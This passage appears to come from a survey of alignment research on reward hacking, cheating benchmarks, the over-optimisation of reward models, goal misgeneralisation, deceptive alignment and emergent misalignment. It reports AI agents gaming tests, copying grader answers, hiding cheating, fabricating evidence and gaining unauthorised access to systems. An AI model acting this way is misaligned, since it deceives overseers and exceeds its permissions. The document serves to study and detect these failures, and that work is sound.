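| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal |
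| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents could change the training objective, the data, the model's internal activations and how it chose words. They couldn't use benchmark data, copy answers from a stronger model or train for more than about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method had closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. With two benchmarks, closing 64% of one gap and 25% of the other gives √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.4, while closing 80% of one and none of the other gives 0.

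Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%.

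Each winning agent method was the best of about 150, so luck inflates its score, while people had supplied only about four ideas per fault. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. They also started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A check on general ability was meant to reject harmful methods, but it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The agents sometimes tried to cheat. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

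In a separate test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose the data.

All this works only for failures that somebody can already measure, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues found that improving on just one benchmark didn't generalise. Some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which would make each test slow. For research with no clear test, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

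### Judging ideas without a test

When there is no benchmark, someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can make that judgment for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were confident and at least two points apart.

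Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions.

Agreement with experts doesn't prove that a proposal would work, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness when models wrote proposals. Experts reviewed AI proposals alongside papers researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

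Poor judgement did little harm to Chen and colleagues' agents, because the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Without a benchmark, a designer might use a model's judgement of each proposal as the reward. But the best model disagreed with the experts on 40% of the TASTE pairs. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with its panel on only 17% of medical criteria, and the model being trained still learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

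## Detecting when a higher reward stops serving the goal

A model that exploits its grader's mistakes is reward hacking, which means raising the training reward in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. For example, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control simulated cars joining a highway. They wanted short average journey times but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks slowed the other traffic slightly and merged, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

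A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the tenth car merges immediately, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second, so the average speed of all ten, including the stopped car, rises to 22.5. But if the tenth car waits ten minutes, the average journey time doubles to 100 seconds.

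When an agent is reward hacking, its training reward usually keeps rising while its measured task performance falls. Early in training both normally rise, because almost any competent behaviour is better than an untrained agent's. The designer can detect the later divergence only by tracking both.

### Rewards that can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could rule the problem out in advance. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy that the agent trains on. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

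J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. This always holds when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or when one of them values all policies equally, but such pairs are of little use.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

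A proxy that does not reverse the true ranking when robots act deterministically may do so when they can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first earns a proxy return of 1 and the second 0.9, but their true returns are 1 and 1.9. The proxy gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, so it would rate the two robots equally if both always cleaned the attic. Because the second robot sometimes skips the attic, the proxy ranks it lower even though its true return is higher.

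Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable pairs are the two useless kinds. The proof relies on the return being a sum of the actions' rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action. Each reward therefore has one direction of change in those frequencies that raises its return fastest. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

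Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps, because some useful unhackable proxy then nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can only rank them in the same order as the first, in the opposite order or as equal. Limiting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because both limits still allow small changes in every direction.

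Even a finite list of policies leaves little freedom to simplify a reward. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two situations and two actions, which has four non-random policies and therefore six pairs. For any strict ranking of the four that a reward can produce, a simpler reward can give equal value to the policies in only one pair. Most neural-network agents also choose actions at random, with probabilities that shift gradually during training, so the finite case seldom applies to them.

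The definition is deliberately strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy that neglects the dishes would solve climate change, even though no robot is likely to find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which an agent is reward hacking if training on the proxy leaves it with a lower true return than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a proxy can misrank many policies and still be useful, but designers need to know how far an agent can train on it before reward hacking begins.

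### When more capable agents do worse

Pan and colleagues tested this in four simulations with nine flawed rewards. They mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| River shooting game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

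In the epidemic simulation, the proxy reward covered health and the economy but left out political consequences. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average, but would have been hard to defend politically. In the insulin simulation, the proxy reward measured medical risk and the true reward measured the patient's total cost. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even though avoiding one $1,350 emergency visit pays for about 4,200 units.

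The abrupt falls are the most troubling for a designer who hopes to extrapolate from small agents. The traffic agents' merging worsened suddenly rather than gradually as their size increased. At some size they switched to a different strategy, and the true reward dropped sharply.

A good correlation between the two rewards gave little protection either. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated across a trained agent's runs even when training had lowered the true reward.

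An agent's capability depends on training time as well as network size. In the river game, neither flawed reward caused trouble as the networks grew, but with longer training on one of them, the true score rose and then fell. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a language model's true score rises and falls as it is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Human judgements on that scale would have been too expensive, so the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers.

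The simplest way to push on a proxy is best-of-n sampling: the language model writes n answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's with a standard quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − bd),

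where a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly exploitation of the proxy eats into it.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.2d, so the score peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. At d = 10 the score is back to 0, the same as the original model's, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the original. The score is 1.6 at both d = 2 and d = 8, so the designer can't tell from a single score which side of the peak the model is on.

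Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers. With a poorer proxy (b = 0.25), the peak is at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers, and its height is 1 instead of 2.5.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, d(a − b ln d). It moved the model much further for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method isn't safe for another. Unlike in Pan and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy didn't over-optimise more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

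### How often current agents cheat

Outside researchers can't see the training curves of most commercial models, so they test the finished agent for habits it may have learned in training. They give it a task with a shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cheat in ten categories of work. In one task, the agent has to locate a photograph from visual clues alone, but the image's metadata points to a file with the answer. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Average cheating rates across the nine agents tested ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%.

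A later benchmark from the security company Gray Swan found much lower rates for some of the newest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figures at the other end. Three models appear in both benchmarks:

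| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both benchmarks show a large gap between developers, but the rates and the worst-scoring model differ between them. They test agents in situations chosen to tempt them to cheat, so neither benchmark measures how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The cheating rate also depends on the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated on 41.6% of CheatBench's tasks with its maker's own tools and on 96.6% with a general-purpose set. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced the rate substantially but didn't reliably bring it to zero.

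The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where agents may attack only certain targets. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to break the rules in some runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

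Reinforcement learning itself plausibly leads models to exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The model whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, while the one that had learned mainly from examples did so in 0.6%. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

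Whether more capable models cheat more depends on the test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on CheatBench than their successors, partly because they found fewer of the shortcuts. AISI found no clear trend with capability. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently reduce the problem while capability rises, but GPT-6 Astra still had a 47% cheating rate on CheatBench.

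### A held-out measure and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to keep part of the task measure out of the agent's reach. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agents could run the visible tests, which checked features one at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

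Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

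Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits how SpecBench defines reward hacking. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the result, regardless of the agent's intent, so an agent that honestly tries to connect the features and fails also has a gap.

Hidden tests may add little on shorter problems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model reading the agent's code was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and that hidden tests improved detection only minimally. A reader can easily notice stored answers in a short program, but not a faulty connection in 50,000 lines.

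The designer can also use a held-out measure to decide when to stop training. The program saves the agent at intervals, scores each saved version on the task measure, and keeps the best one once the score has stopped improving. On the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, stopping at d = 6 instead of 5 lowers the score only from 2.5 to 2.4. Stopping late matters more when the score falls abruptly, as in Pan and colleagues' simulations, so the designer needs frequent checks and saved versions to return to. Phan and colleagues describe how Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

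Choosing versions by their visible test scores can widen the gap between those scores and held-out scores. In SpecBench, the coding agent Codex had its largest gap when the search kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. A held-out measure can become unreliable in the same way if researchers use it to choose among hundreds of versions, so they need to check the winner on fresh tests. The measure must also reward the intended behavior, unlike the benchmark score that rewarded humanoids for flailing.

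### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

When the task measure is too expensive to check often, the designer can limit how far the agent moves from a policy that people already trust. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

training reward = proxy reward − c × KL divergence from the trusted policy.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the model settle sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

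The penalty still requires a decision about how far is too far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the answer to the amount of preference data. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimising the proxy.

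Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the best possible gain by about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this shape explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the gold score. The law shows how the limit on distance should grow with the data, but it doesn't give the limit's exact value because nobody knows p for a real system.

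Comparing an agent's choices with a trusted agent's can also help detect when a higher reward stops serving the goal. Pan and colleagues made this comparison at regular points in a run and tested whether large differences identified the agents with low true reward. Guessing would score 50% on this test and perfect detection 100%.

| Task | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
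| Highway merge, speed rewarded | 55% | 71% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 75% | 57% |
| Epidemic policy | 60% | 88% |

No detector worked on every task, and the scores are rough because each task involved only 10 to 23 agents. A large difference can also mean the agent has found something better, and a small, well-aimed change can do a lot of damage.

Another approach is to correct the proxy reward instead of restraining the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to revise the proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is no worse than the trusted policy.

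### Several reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and reward the agent only where they agree. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 7, 7 and 7. Both answers average 7, but a cautious designer uses the lowest score as the reward, so the first answer gets 3 and the second gets 7. The 9s may come from a quirk that the third model doesn't share.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining models, or scoring doubtful answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation. But these methods work only where the models disagree, so they can't correct a bias that the models all learned from the same raters, such as a preference for long answers.

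### Reviewing runs

A good task score doesn't prove that the agent did the task. In one of Thaman's tests, an agent had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 model took two steps: it found a file that belonged to the grader and copied the answers from it. The output was correct, so only a record of which files the agent had opened revealed the shortcut.

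Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models' written reasoning sometimes reveals cheating, and 72% of the exploits in Thaman's tests came with an explicit justification. But the models AISI tested often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step.

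People therefore need to read some of the runs, but random sampling finds rare problems slowly. If 1% of runs involve hacking, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes a sample of about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Most teams let a program flag suspicious runs and have people check the program. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a manual check of 400 flagged submissions that confirmed every one. This suggests that the program raises few false alarms, but checking only flagged submissions can't reveal the hacks it missed.

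Thaman found 3 false alarms in 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, exploits could still be present in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Rules written for known exploits could also miss new kinds.

Designers can then use what reviewers find to fix the environment. Thaman removed access to files such as the grader's and made similar changes elsewhere, which cut exploits from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to look for such weaknesses in benchmarks, guided by eight flaws that recur in past incidents.

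Waiting for the next scheduled review may be too slow when agents have access to real systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring is meant to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has built a similar tool.

Pre-release checks can miss serious problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a hacking task that an agent can complete only by breaking the rules.

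## When the agent learns a different goal from the one rewarded

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Training strengthens behaviour that scored well in the situations the agent met. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the one the designer meant. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

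Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high training reward for the wrong behaviour. An agent that misgeneralises gets a low reward in the new situation because it competently pursues a different goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the problem. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

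"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that has learned to run right rather than to seek the coin can still succeed often, because it will bump into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental successes, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see.

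When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and more random levels improved the result further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins placed throughout only its rightmost fifth.

A little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing it somewhere inside a region at the top right. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large. The designer also has to know which feature to vary. Agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in their own mazes, where shape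 usually mattered more.

An agent can learn a different goal from the one rewarded even when the two don't match perfectly in training. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so finding keys was the hard part. With the ratio reversed, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

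Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by calculating the probability that a run came from an agent pursuing some goal rather than from a mechanism with no goal. The probability was more than 99.9% for a policy that kept walking to where the goal used to be on a small grid, and about 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The method becomes impractical in large environments because it has to consider every goal the agent might have.

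### A learner with its own objective

The CoinRun agent may have nothing inside it that resembles a goal. It could simply have a strong habit of moving right. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked whether training could produce something more deliberate. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If a trained network is an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", and they call its objective a mesa-objective. Their argument runs as follows:

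1. Training selects a network for what it does and doesn't directly choose any objective inside it.
2. In varied environments, a network that searches for good actions can do better than one that relies on fixed habits.
3. Training can reach such a network through a series of small improvements.
4. Many internal objectives would produce good behaviour in training, and most of them differ from the reward elsewhere.
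5. A network with one of these objectives could therefore pursue the wrong goal skilfully in a new situation.

A simple model supports the claim about varied environments. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment has N situations, each needing its own policy. If it takes f(x) bits of training to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, each situation gets

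(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose each bit of search ability takes 20 bits of training and helps in every situation. With ten situations, the same training could instead provide 2 bits of ready-made habits for each, so habits are better. With 100 situations, it could provide only 0.2 bits for each, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They thought that most networks of the time relied on habits and that none was a dangerous mesa-optimiser.

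Networks such as RL², which learn how to learn, have been cited as evidence that training can produce optimisation. But we can't tell from how well a network learns whether it represents an objective and searches for actions that achieve it.

An agent may learn a stand-in for the objective it was rewarded for. For example, a robot meant to keep a floor clean might learn to maximise the number of times it sweeps up dust. This works well until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A stand-in can also be easier to pursue than the real objective. Evolution selects for spreading genes, but people want food, company and freedom from pain. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have no reason to avoid stubbing a toe until they worked out that it slightly lowers their chance of reproducing twenty years later.

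The case that most worries Hubinger and colleagues is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in training to protect an objective different from the one rewarded. Suppose the reward is for reaching corner A, but the network's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs, and training can change the network only after each of the first two. If the network goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the other three.

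This can happen only if the network's objective extends beyond the next training update. The network must also represent roughly what training rewards, and predict that training will end or no longer be able to change it. Adding more varied training levels might then not help as it did in CoinRun, because the network would do what the designer wanted on every level it recognised as training.

### Whether the agent seeks reward

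The alignment researcher Alex Turner questions a different assumption, that a capable agent will want reward itself. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal above all else. He also argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes the agent than as a measure of how good each outcome is.

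In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button when an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the agent learns about the button and is able to press it. Its training has never strengthened pressing buttons, so it may have no reason to start. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries everything, and real agents don't. Similarly, most people never try a highly addictive drug, however rewarding it would be.

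The main objection is that training favours whatever gets the most reward. Once an agent understands how its trainer assigns reward, aiming for reward gets it at least as much as aiming to do the task, and more wherever the trainer makes a mistake. This objection is strong when an agent explores widely under a flawed reward, but weaker when it never encounters those mistakes.

Turner's argument is compatible with much of what Hubinger and colleagues argue. They also hold that nobody can simply install the reward as the agent's objective. Both accounts predict what happened in CoinRun, but they differ in emphasis. If training produces a mesa-optimiser, the agent should make new plans to pursue one stable objective in unfamiliar situations. If reward mainly builds up tendencies, the agent's behaviour should reflect which actions earned reward and in what order, and its tendencies may conflict.

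In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues found such a disagreement. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The researchers say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

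Brown and Young's results are more mixed. They trained 108 agents in mazes, some to fetch a single object and others to fetch one object in a first stage and another in a second. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. A single score for each object, calculated from some of the pairs, predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, as they would if they had a stable objective.

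Those preferences also depended on the order of training, and reversing the stages could change them substantially. After the second stage, the agent was still attracted to features of the first object, even when they no longer earned reward. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. This supports Turner's view that reward leaves lasting traces, but behaviour in a maze can't show whether a consistent ranking comes from habits or internal search.

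### Reward hacking that spreads

A related problem with language models is that they can learn something general from a narrow fault in their reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training environments, where the models could pass the tests without solving the problem. The models learned about these hacks either from hints in the prompt or from extra training on synthetic documents that described them.

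Models that learned to hack also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. They cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training. None of this had earned them reward. The researchers' most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Models trained this way still hacked but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

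Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings in *Shallow Beliefs* with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on a combined score from ten measures. When the prompt added that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that had never hacked.

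The reward and the hacking were the same with and without that sentence, but the resulting agents were different. This fits Turner's description of reward better than the idea that a reward directly specifies a goal. Plausibly, hacking against the developer's wishes strengthens a general tendency to behave badly, and hacking with permission does not because the agent is following instructions.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when challenged. But after the model learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, while the models without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Other documents, which linked reward hacking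 to judging actions by their consequences, had the intended effect once the model learned to hack. The researchers suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. A model's statements about its values are therefore poor evidence of how later training will change it.

The spread of misbehaviour is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models. Most learned to hack, but only some became noticeably misaligned. Among the models trained on documents alone, the worst misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which a trading assistant can gain influence by inventing evidence against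 a colleague. The model did so 65% of the time. Jose and Stastny note that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of hackable coding tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both models became frequent hackers, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before starting. They showed essentially no wider misalignment. They sought reward more often in some new environments, which counts against the strongest reading of Turner's claim. But they often failed to look for easy exploits, so they seemed to have learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive for reward. The difference from Anthropic's result could come from the models, the variety of the tasks or the absence of synthetic documents.

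Inoculation has its own limits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked nearly every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. This is the intended result, but it means the models can still hack and could do so under a similar prompt. Riché and Warncke reran seven earlier set-ups to investigate this in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. The prompt's wording also matters. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose notes that the crude line "You are a malicious evil assistant" had worked in earlier studies, but found that complex traits needed more specific prompts. Anthropic reports that an effective prompt can be difficult to pick in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

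### Looking for a reward that produces concern for others

Inoculation changes what a model learns from a flawed reward. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who had objected to Silver and Sutton's adaptive rewards, called for a field of reward function design to look for better reward functions. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

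Byrnes's main evidence that a better reward function exists comes from people. He regards the brain as a reinforcement learner, which some neuroscientists dispute, and innate drives as its reward function. Under this reward function, pain is bad, food is good when one is hungry, and other people's feelings matter. It leads at least some people, some of the time, to compassion and respect for social norms. If researchers understood how, they might be able to build something similar.

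Byrnes thinks the important difference is what triggers the reward. Nearly all rewards in machine learning depend on outward behaviour, so a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, and a capable agent may learn to lie more carefully. But a person can feel bad just from thinking about a friend's suffering, even if the friend is far away and will never know. Byrnes hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise people when they are physically present and then applies that knowledge to thoughts about absent people. This learning pauses when nobody is there, so people don't gradually discover that they can wrong an absent friend without feeling bad.

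One commenter objected that no single reward can be safe under strong optimisation, because pushing any one number high enough tends to lead to extreme behaviour. In the commenter's view, designers also need to rely on the model's earlier training, outside constraints and inspection of its internals. Byrnes replied, in line with his case against Silver and Sutton, that theorists should first look for a family of rewards with some safe members, and that he would also want to know if none exists.

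He also suggests relaxing the optimisation by pausing the agent's learning, much as the brain pauses its own. The brain's pauses keep a person's desires from fitting the reward so closely that they exploit its errors. Byrnes concedes that the agent's desires would then depend heavily on its early experience. The agent would also have to extend those desires to situations that training never covered, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.
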